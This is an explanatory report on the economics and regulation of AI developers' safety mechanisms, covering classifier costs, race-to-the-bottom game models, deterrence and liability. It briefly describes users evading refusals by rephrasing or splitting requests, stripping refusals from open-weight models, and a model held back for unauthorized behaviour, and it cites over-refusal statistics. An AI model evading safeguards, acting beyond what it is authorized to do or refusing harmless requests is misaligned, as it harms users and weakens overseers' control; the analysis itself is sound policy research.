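# What Would Keep Generative AI Developers from Removing Safety Mechanisms: Regulatory and Economic Incentives

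## Safety mechanisms, what they cost and who bears the harm

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to requests. A firm that trains such a model is its developer, and a firm that builds a product on someone else's model is a deployer. Developers usually limit what their models will do. A safety mechanism, or guardrail, is any measure a developer takes to prevent its model from harming users or anyone else.

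These measures cost money, take time and annoy some customers. A developer without them may release its product sooner and please more people. Whether developers drop a mechanism, and which fines, lawsuits, insurance terms or customer demands would stop them, depends on how much it burdens them and on who suffers when it is missing.

### The main mechanisms

Five kinds come up again and again.

- Trained refusals. People rate a model's answers during training, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate well. The finished model declines a request for instructions on building a bomb at home.
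- Input and output filters. A separate program, often called a classifier, reads the request or the answer and steps in if it looks dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. If a user asks for help breaking into a computer network, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch.
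- Age checks. The service asks for or estimates a user's age and sets tighter limits for minors, so that a chatbot might write an erotic story for an adult and decline to write it for a fifteen-year-old.
- Pre-release tests. The developer looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone outside can use the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.
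- Staged or delayed release. A few trusted users get the model first, or get features that others do not. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI planned to confine the most advanced cybersecurity features of an earlier Astra model to a small group of testers.

None of these mechanisms is reliable on its own. Users get round refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey written by more than 100 experts. Developers therefore combine several mechanisms on one model. This works poorly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot recall the files.

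### Four costs

The safety cost of a mechanism is what its developer spends on staff and computing for it, plus the delay, weaker performance and lost customers it causes.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives unusually exact figures for the computing costs of two generations of filters, aimed mainly at requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first generation cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%. In the second, a probe that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier, which reduced the extra computing cost to about 1%. A developer that switched off such a filter would save almost nothing on its computing bill. However, these figures cover one firm and a narrow set of topics, and other mechanisms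 remain expensive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring for unauthorized actions whenever outside customers have the model use tools, "with significant compute cost". Safety mechanisms also require staff time. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break through Anthropic's second-generation filters.

The commercial cost of delay is harder to measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the firm held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, just before OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared, and that this had "real commercial consequences". In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its newest model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model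 over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei has an interest in presenting the firm's restraint as a sacrifice, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but that day's rise gives no sign that investors punished the delay.

Weaker performance often takes the form of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example from a standard set of test questions: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" would block this question from a student worried about an exam.

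Safety classifiers affect some users much more than others. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious and reported that they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects results from outside tests in which they triggered more often, on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and about 35% in a test of long professional tasks. The testing firm Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting the older model answer whatever Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. The second method lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took the model from second place to 94th. Filters that a novelist would hardly notice would make much of the product unavailable to a biologist. The customers most affected are thus a small group with a strong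 reason to switch to a competitor.

Lost customers are the least visible of the four costs, since customers seldom say why they leave. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it can spot attacks. In one documented case, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions on those terms. Developers can limit such losses by setting different safeguards for different customers. Anthropic, for example, sells the model behind Fable 5 to selected security organizations as Claude Mythos 5, at the same price but without the cybersecurity filters.

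### Who is protected

Some mechanisms protect the user, for instance by stopping the model from giving dangerous medical advice. Developers have a commercial reason to keep these even where no law requires it, because a customer who is harmed may leave, complain publicly or sue. However, customers struggle to judge how safe an AI product is and may choose on features instead (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*), which weakens this incentive. Some users also regard the protection as a defect and want it removed.

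Other mechanisms protect people who have no dealings with the developer. One example is a filter that blocks non-consensual intimate images, which are sexual pictures of a real person made without that person's agreement. Without the filter, the user gets the picture and the developer gets a subscription fee, while the person pictured bears the harm and cannot respond by cancelling a subscription. Economists call this harm an externality because it falls on someone who is neither the seller nor the buyer. The filter makes the product less appealing to customers who run into it, and the people it protects pay the developer nothing.

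Bengio and colleagues use the same example in their passage on market failures, where firms acting in their own interest do less than would be best for society. They argue that developers have the least reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Competition makes this worse, since a firm that holds a model back for more testing may lose sales to a less careful rival. It is unclear whether the courts will make up for these weak incentives, because victims may be unable to connect an injury to a particular design decision, and responsibility is spread over developers, deployers and users.

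That passage is mostly economic reasoning, hedged with "may", and does not measure how much safety effort competition has displaced. One observation in the same report loosely fits this reasoning. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that name the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. These frameworks tend to give non-consensual intimate images less emphasis than other risks. The fit is only loose because developers wrote the frameworks chiefly with catastrophes such as biological weapons in mind. Those are externalities too, which suggests that the size of a possible disaster, and the public attention it draws, can matter as much as who the victims are.

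A safety mechanism can also protect the developer. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Anthropic justifies the classifier as a way to stop powerful models from spreading without safeguards. The classifier also makes the firm's main product harder for competitors to copy, so Anthropic would have reason to keep it even without safety laws.

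### The firm's account of gains and losses

A developer that cares only about profit keeps a mechanism when

expected fines + damages + lost customers + dearer insurance > extra profit from removal + cost saved.

Each item on the left is an expected amount, so it depends on both the likelihood and the size of the loss. The extra profit on the right can come from new users, heavier use or an earlier release.

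In a hypothetical case, an image filter costs $5 million a year to run, and the developer would earn another $20 million without it, so removing it is worth $25 million. If the developer expects removal to bring $6 million in fines, $4 million in damages, $8 million in lost business customers and $2 million in higher insurance premiums, the total is $20 million, and it removes the filter. It would keep the filter if it also expected to lose one more business customer worth $6 million. The harm to the people in the pictures might come to $100 million, but the developer counts only the $10 million it expects to pay in fines and damages. Most of the incentives worth studying make the developer pay for more of that harm.

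Firms have reasoned this way before. Grey and Segerie recall the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. According to the 1977 account they draw on, Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost it less than a recall and kept producing the car. Such a calculation omits other motives. Managers may keep a safety mechanism at a loss because they believe in it, or because their engineers would resign if it were removed. But outsiders cannot easily verify such conviction, and it can disappear when the people who hold it leave the company.

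### Two pressures, and several ways to give in

One reason developers may remove safety mechanisms is that users want fewer limits. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included a hidden restriction on using the model for AI research. Researchers, developers and policy experts protested within hours, and the firm had walked back the policy by the next day (Fortune, 2026). The restriction was both secret and inconvenient, so it is unclear which caused the anger, but the episode shows how quickly a developer may respond to its users.

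The other pressure comes from faster-moving rivals, and it would exist even if no user minded the limits. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put the two firms on different release timelines as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

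User demand mainly pushes developers to weaken refusals, filters and age checks, which people encounter while using the product. The pressure to release quickly mainly affects tests and staged release, which most customers never see. A remedy for one pressure may not address the other. If all the leading developers agreed to test their models for the same number of weeks, none would fall behind by testing, but the agreement would not reduce demand for fake nudes of classmates. The two pressures combine when a rival wins customers by offering an unrestricted model, one with few or no refusals.

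Developers can give in without removing a safety mechanism outright. They can leave a filter running but have it act only at a higher level of suspicion. They can apply a limit only in countries where the law requires it, a possibility that matters in the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Or they can never build the mechanism, which saves both development and running costs and leaves no date on which anything changed. Records of what developers have done will therefore show removals far more often than omissions. A law that punished only removal would even give a cautious lawyer grounds to advise against building the filter in the first place.

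Some safeguards can be loosened without reducing safety, because some refusals prevent no harm. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users could now get help with everyday tasks such as reading their lab results. According to Anthropic, most of the eliminated switches had been errors, so the 85% figure would overstate any loss of protection.

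*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) offers broader evidence that models that refuse more are not necessarily safer. The study tested 21 models on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on harmful ones. The share of harmless requests refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often a model complied with harmful requests (r = −0.032). Airavata, which refused harmless requests most often, still complied with 11.70% of the harmful ones. Because the study compares models from different developers, some much better made than others, it does not show that a developer can relax a particular filter without making the model less safe. A filter that needs stronger grounds before it blocks anything will usually let more harmful requests through. To tell whether a change made a filter more accurate or just weaker, one needs to measure the share of harmless requests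 the model refuses and the share of harmful requests it answers, both before and after the change.

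## Models of competition: when a developer cuts safety to keep up

A developer's gain from dropping a filter depends partly on whether its rivals keep theirs. Economists analyse such choices as games, in which each firm's profit depends on what all the firms decide. In the simplest case, two developers, A and B, sell similar chatbots, and each must choose whether to keep its safety mechanisms before it knows the other's choice. The table gives their profits in invented units.

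| | B keeps its mechanisms | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its mechanisms | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A drops them | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or drop their safety mechanisms. If B keeps its mechanisms, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them, because customers who want fewer limits leave B for A. If B drops its mechanisms, A earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A therefore earns one unit more by dropping them, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop their mechanisms and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping them. Both would sign an enforceable agreement to keep their mechanisms, but a promise alone would not hold, because each would earn more by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is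 the usual model of a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do.

Stronger user demand for an unrestricted model raises the reward for dropping safety mechanisms alone, say from 4 to 6. In a single round, both firms drop theirs at either reward. The size of the reward matters when they compete repeatedly, as developers do with each release. Suppose each firm keeps its mechanisms until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, whereas it would earn 3 each round by keeping them. Keeping them is worthwhile if the firm values a unit of profit in the next round at half a unit today or more. If the reward for dropping alone is 6, that threshold rises to three quarters, and a developer short of cash may not value future profit that highly.

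With the higher reward, the two firms together now earn 7 when one drops its restrictions and 6 when both keep them. A single owner of both would therefore want to sell one restricted chatbot and one unrestricted one, so a merger would not remove pressure that comes from users.

The result of the single round depends on the order of the four profits, not their exact size. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about a similar table for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. It then disputes the order in that table, arguing that racing brings serious risks and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think.

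The order is open to dispute for a chatbot filter too. If bad publicity cut the lone remover's profit from 4 to 2.5, A would do best to keep its mechanisms when B keeps and to drop them when B drops. Its choice would then turn on how far it trusts B. With these numbers, A keeps its mechanisms if it puts the chance that B will do so above two in three. (A fine of more than 1 unit in the original game would go further and make keeping the better choice whatever B did.)

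### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early account of this problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies, like those in other industries, some reason to be careful, but that these incentives look weaker in AI and that competition weakens them further by rewarding speed. They also believed that many companies would prefer a more careful industry. If so, the companies face a collective action problem, in which they all want an outcome that none can bring about alone. Five factors make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the two-firm game.

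- High trust: each developer expects the others to keep their mechanisms.
- Shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, which raises the 3.
- Low exposure: a firm that cooperates alone loses little, which raises the 1.
- Low advantage: a firm that exploits the others' restraint gains little, which lowers the 4.
- Shared downside: all lose heavily if nobody cooperates, which lowers the 2.

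Trust makes no difference in the original game, because A drops its mechanisms even when it is certain that B will keep its own. Trust matters only when the advantage of dropping alone is low enough, as in the version where a firm that does so earns 2.5. The other factors also help in that version. If a firm that kept its mechanisms alone earned 1.5 instead of 1, A would keep its own if it believed the chance of B doing the same was above one half, rather than above two thirds. User demand for unrestricted models has the opposite effect, because it raises the advantage of dropping alone and can make trust irrelevant again.

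### Racing for a single prize

The two-firm game leaves out time, but much of the worry about AI is that developers will skimp on safety to finish first. In the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, several teams compete to build the first successful AI, and precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes the model as assuming that all the other teams stop once one succeeds, and that whether a catastrophe follows depends only on how careful the winner was. Armstrong and his coauthors mainly examined how the teams' choices change with what they know about their own strength and position in the race.

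*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce money, chips and staff between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Without rivals, a firm gains only an earlier arrival from extra speed, but with rivals it also improves its odds of beating them, so it shifts resources out of safety. When every firm does this, their efforts to get ahead largely cancel out, but they have still done less safety work.

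This is why more firms make the race riskier in the model. The comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, so adding firms leaves each with less, and more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A firm may even race when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. An invented example shows how this can be rational. The prize is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe would do 200 worth of harm to every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. With two firms and a 20% chance of catastrophe, the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. With five firms cutting corners and a 40% chance, the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 ×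 200 = −20, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that watches a rival win can expect −80, because it faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Bueno de Mesquita suggested to the school that this helps explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. Self-interest may also explain these requests. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

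Whether extra resources help also depends on the critical number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can still lower the chance that AGI proves catastrophic, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. In a crowded market, it raises that chance. Restricting access to chips could therefore increase the risk where there are only a few developers. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest, and the three economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed.

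### Whether more rivals mean more risk

In Polborn's earlier model, the number of firms has the opposite effect. Players compete for a prize, and each decides how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but the loosest player's choice sets the risk for everyone. The benefit of loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction falls from 1/4 with two players to 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four, because a small edge is less likely to decide a contest with more players. If the prize is small relative to the loss from a catastrophe, players take the most risk when there are only two of them.

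The two models treat an extra firm differently. In the 2026 paper, the firm takes a share of a fixed stock of resources, and safety and speed both draw on that stock. In the 2025 paper, the firm brings its own technology, and the only drawback of restraint is lost competitive strength. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger between developers would need to know which model is closer to reality.

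Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a related race. Each lab has its own stock of computing power (compute) and decides what share of it to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all of them, while an early finisher has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab in this race accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated danger by at least

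Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the rate at which the lab discounts profits per month of waiting, κ measures how much a month's lead improves its odds, and π is the prize's share of the total stakes. The first term contains N because each lab's speed adds one Nth of the industry's danger, while the lab keeps the full benefit of finishing sooner. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from the other N − 1 labs. For three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another.

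In Gan's main scenario, labs spend 11% of their compute on capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. When Gan lets each additional lab add its own danger to the total, the incentive to race no longer rises steadily with the number of labs, but total risk still grows in every case as the number goes from one to five. These results support Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on the direction of the effect but do not establish its size, because the 75% is one forecasting group's judgement for a particular scenario and Gan built the rest of the calculation around it.

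### How far one firm's restraint spreads

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told the Harris School that if one firm could credibly commit to slower, safer work, its rivals would feel less urgency and slow down too, which could leave all the firms better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals who expected the firm to speed up again would have no reason to slow down.

In Gan's scenario, one lab's restraint leads its rivals to cut back, but only modestly. If a common rule cut all three labs to a research share of 0.06%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one lab cut its share to that level, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability would fall to 57%. One lab's restraint would therefore achieve about 27% of the rule's reduction in probability. If that lab cut its share only to 10%, its rivals would reduce theirs only to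 46%.

Gan finds that when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as valuable as what each lab keeps without winning it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much, and with four, more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. One lab's promise to be careful is therefore most likely to make others more careful when there are very few developers and the prize is very large.

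In these calculations, each lab chooses only once, at the start. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and mutual restraint. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Under mutual restraint, equally advanced firms pause near the threshold, knowing that if one pulls ahead, the other will race to catch up.

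Competing firms can hold back without a law, but only if the shared danger is serious enough and each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This is a particular problem for pre-release tests, because a rival can try a public chatbot and notice that a filter is gone, but cannot easily tell that a competitor has cut its testing from eight weeks to three.

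### Where product guardrails do not fit

All of these race models give a large prize to whoever gets ahead, and Gan's results depend heavily on it. When the prize no longer depends on speed, the three labs cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 0.33%, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%. Part of this effect is built in, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The prize matters less when the danger is lower. When the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the prize explains on average 44% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

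In many markets, the first company to release a product does not win a decisive prize. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that later entrants can build on the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation, and that these advantages may outweigh those of being first. They added that AI development may be a race without a finishing line. A developer that releases a chatbot a month late loses a month's sales and perhaps some customers for good, but it can compete again with its next model. Developers may still act on the belief that a decisive prize exists. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

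Safety research does not always have to take compute from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator who moves compute from serving customers to extra safety research and leaves capability research alone. Done early, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. AI progress would not slow, but customers would get less service, and a developer that did this alone might lose them to a rival.

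Some safety mechanisms barely slow a developer down. Pre-release tests and staged release do delay a product, and the race models describe them fairly well. But a finished filter that costs as little to run as Anthropic's newer ones diverts almost no resources from research. If a developer removes such a filter, it is more likely because users dislike it, and the two-firm game describes that situation better than a race does. Other safety work improves the product directly, such as preventing a coding assistant from deleting its users' files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and concludes that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident. It also argues that firms still neglect catastrophic risks, where the race for market share leaves little room for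 their long-term interests.

The race models assume that harm falls on all firms alike, and of their assumptions this one fits everyday guardrails worst. In these models, a developer's own care doesn't protect it if a rival causes the catastrophe. Customers harmed by a chatbot, however, can leave the firm that supplied it, and a more careful rival may win their business. In the two-firm game, this lowers the payoff of 4 for dropping safeguards alone. If that payoff falls below the 3 each firm gets when both keep their safeguards, neither has a reason to drop them alone.

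Customers can push developers toward safety only if they can tell which product is safer. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI systems to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers can punish visible failures more easily than rare ones, so their pressure gives developers more reason to keep a refusal that journalists can test in an afternoon than a safeguard against an attack that has not happened yet.

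Developers are more tempted to cut safety when the harm falls on outsiders than they are in the race models. In those models, a developer loses its own business in a catastrophe, which gives it some reason to hold back. When an image tool produces fake nudes of strangers, the harm itself may not affect the developer or its rivals, so they have no shared danger to avoid and little reason to hold back together. A scandal could create a shared danger by bringing burdensome regulation on the whole industry, which Askell and colleagues count among the drawbacks of releasing unsafe products. But a firm that dropped its filter would keep all the extra sales and share the burden of regulation with its rivals.

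## Models of enforcement: how large a penalty must be and who must face it

A fine changes a developer's choice only to the extent that the developer expects to pay it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary decision, in which a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and money would bring elsewhere. His analysis covered offences from murder to tax evasion and traffic violations, and it also fits a firm deciding whether to drop a filter that the law requires.

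Let G be the extra profit from dropping the filter, F the penalty, and p the chance that the firm has to pay it. A firm that cares only about its average result keeps the filter if

pF > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

Suppose removing a safety mechanism earns a developer $200 million and the chance of a penalty is one in four. To deter removal, the penalty must exceed $200 million ÷ 0.25 = $800 million. A $500 million fine has an expected cost of only $125 million, so removal would still leave the firm $75 million ahead on average.

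The chance of a penalty varies a great deal between safety mechanisms. Anyone can check whether a public chatbot still refuses a request, so a regulator might catch four in five removals of that safeguard. A penalty just above $250 million would then be enough to deter a developer that stood to gain $200 million. If the developer stood to gain the same amount by secretly shortening pre-release tests, and regulators caught one case in fifty, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

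A government can deter violations by raising either the penalty or the chance of it. Raising fines is cheaper, since a fine only moves money from one party to another, while catching more offenders takes investigators and courts. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average result, a very small chance of a very large fine keeps society's costs lowest. In practice, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme, many statutes cap fines, and no firm can pay more than it has.

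Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, people who like risk are deterred more by a rise in the chance of a penalty than by a proportional rise in its size, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Judges commonly report that certainty deters better than severity, which in this model implies that offenders like risk. A start-up that will fail without a hit product may also like risk, and more frequent inspections would then deter it more than a higher maximum fine.

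Becker argued that some offences do too little harm to justify the cost of preventing them. This matters for filters that mostly block harmless requests. If dropping such a filter earns a developer $200 million and does $10 million of harm, and the chance of being penalized is one in four, a penalty based on the harm would be $40 million. The developer would still profit from dropping the filter. A penalty above $800 million would remove that profit, but it would prevent only $10 million of harm. However, penalties based on harm can be difficult to set, because harm is often harder to measure than a firm's extra sales.

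### Penalties in the two-firm game

In the original two-firm game, an expected penalty above 1 is enough to make each developer keep its safety mechanisms. If a firm that removes them has a one-in-four chance of being penalized, the actual penalty must be above 4, which is all that a firm earns when it is the only one to remove them.

When user demand is stronger, a firm that drops its safety mechanisms alone earns 6 instead of 4. That is 3 more than it would earn by keeping them, so the expected penalty must exceed 3 to make keeping them the best choice whatever the rival does. At the same odds of being penalized, the actual penalty must exceed 12. The next table shows the profits when demand is high and the expected penalty is 2.

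| | B keeps its mechanisms | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its mechanisms | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A drops them | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

Firm A does better to drop its safety mechanisms and pay the occasional fine if firm B keeps its own, but to keep them if B drops its own. The likely result is one restricted chatbot and one unrestricted one. If demand grows after a regulator sets the penalty, the penalty could become too small to deter one firm from dropping its mechanisms, while still deterring the other from following.

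Smaller penalties can still help when firms compete repeatedly. In the high-demand game without a penalty, mutual restraint lasted only if each firm valued next round's profit at least three quarters as much as today's. An expected penalty e below 1 lowers that threshold to (3 − e)/4. With e = 0.8, the threshold is 0.55, so a fine too small to work in a single round could keep moderately patient firms from abandoning restraint.

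### When the law covers only one firm

Now suppose demand is at its original level and A faces an expected penalty of 2, while B operates from a country where the regulator cannot reach it. B drops its mechanisms, as it would have done anyway. A keeps its mechanisms because it earns 1 with them and 0 without them. Both firms would have earned 2 without the law, so the law halves A's profit and doubles B's to 4.

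How much harm this prevents depends on how easily users can switch. If 70% of A's customers who want fake nudes move to B, the law prevents at most 30% of the harm that A's tool would have done. Raising A's fine would not prevent any more, since A already complies. Extending the law to every firm that sells in the regulator's market, wherever the firm is based, would do more, provided the regulator can collect the fines. If it can't, p is close to zero for B even though the law applies to it.

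A law that covers only one firm can be enough if the other would rather not be alone in removing its safety mechanisms. In the version of the game where bad publicity cut the lone remover's profit to 2.5, each firm wanted to keep its mechanisms as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If the law binds A, B can trust A to keep its mechanisms and earns 3 by keeping its own, so both firms keep them although only A faces a fine. Partial coverage thus works much better when firms would remove mechanisms out of distrust for each other than when they would do so to meet strong user demand.

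### Liability after harm or rules before it

Courts can also make a developer pay damages to the people it has harmed, without a regulator first deciding which mechanisms it needs. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared lawsuits with safety rules. Each firm in the model spends an amount x on care, which lowers the chance a(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the firm minimizes x + a(x)h. A firm that faces only lawsuits minimizes

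x + a(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is what the firm owns. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, the firm has $2 billion, and victims sue half the time. The firm then treats the accident as a loss of $1 billion, a tenth of the real harm, and takes too little care. It is also judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages, so any harm beyond $2 billion costs it nothing.

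A safety rule avoids both problems because the firm must comply before anyone is hurt. But regulators know less than firms about the risk each firm creates. In Shavell's model, the regulator must set one standard for all firms, and the best it can do is set the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. That standard is too strict for a grammar checker and too lax for a model that can help design viruses. Lawsuits let the firm decide how much care to take, and the firm knows its own product better than the regulator does.

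Rules therefore work better than lawsuits when firms pose similar risks, when they could not pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell argued that victims might not sue if the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. For example, the person pictured in a fake intimate image may never learn which model produced it. In a catastrophe, the harm could exceed what the developer is able to pay. Lawsuits look more useful when a coding assistant deletes a business customer's files, because the customer knows whom to sue and can afford a lawyer. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) also considered administrative costs, and judged that societies had broadly been sensible to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment and leave typical accidents to the courts.

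If lawsuits provide a reasonable but incomplete incentive, the best policy in the model combines them with a rule. The rule can be more lenient than it would need to be without lawsuits, because the threat of being sued pushes riskier firms to do more than the rule requires. This is a reason not to let a developer escape liability by showing that it met the legal minimum. Schwartzstein and Shleifer reached a different conclusion for industries where innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator. They argue that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products there, so compliance with a safety standard should sometimes rule out lawsuits entirely. Which conclusion fits AI depends on whether developers are currently too cautious or too careless, and that may differ between a medical chatbot and an image generator.

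The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court considers adequate. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explained that both lead to the right amount of care if courts know what that amount is and can see what the firm did. A court can easily establish that a developer switched off a filter, but it will struggle to judge how hard the developer's testers tried to break the model. A negligence rule gives no incentive for precautions that courts cannot observe. Strict liability encourages these precautions too, because the firm pays less whenever it prevents harm.

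For visible precautions, though, negligence can deter more strongly than strict liability. Suppose a product does $20 million of harm with a filter and $100 million without it, and the firm pays all damages it owes. Under strict liability, removing the filter adds $80 million to the firm's damages, raising them from $20 million to $100 million. Under negligence, if courts treat the filter as adequate care, removing it adds the full $100 million, because the firm owes nothing while the filter is in place.

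Shavell also distinguished harm to customers from harm to strangers. If customers can see how risky each product is, they pay less for the dangerous ones, and firms take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, so without liability no firm takes any. When the victims are strangers, firms' incentive to take care has to come entirely from liability or regulation.

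### Charging early for harms no firm could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way for lawsuits to deter judgment-proof firms. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil wrote in Noema, compensation would bankrupt the company behind it, which would then have no financial reason to care about further harm. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes of this sort. He would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a system causes a smaller harm that came close to being much worse. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for firms to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

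In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. It also has a 1 in 100 chance of a related near miss that would do $5 million of harm. For the developer to expect to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk, a court ruling on the near miss must add $1 billion ($10 million ÷ 0.01) to the $5 million in compensation.

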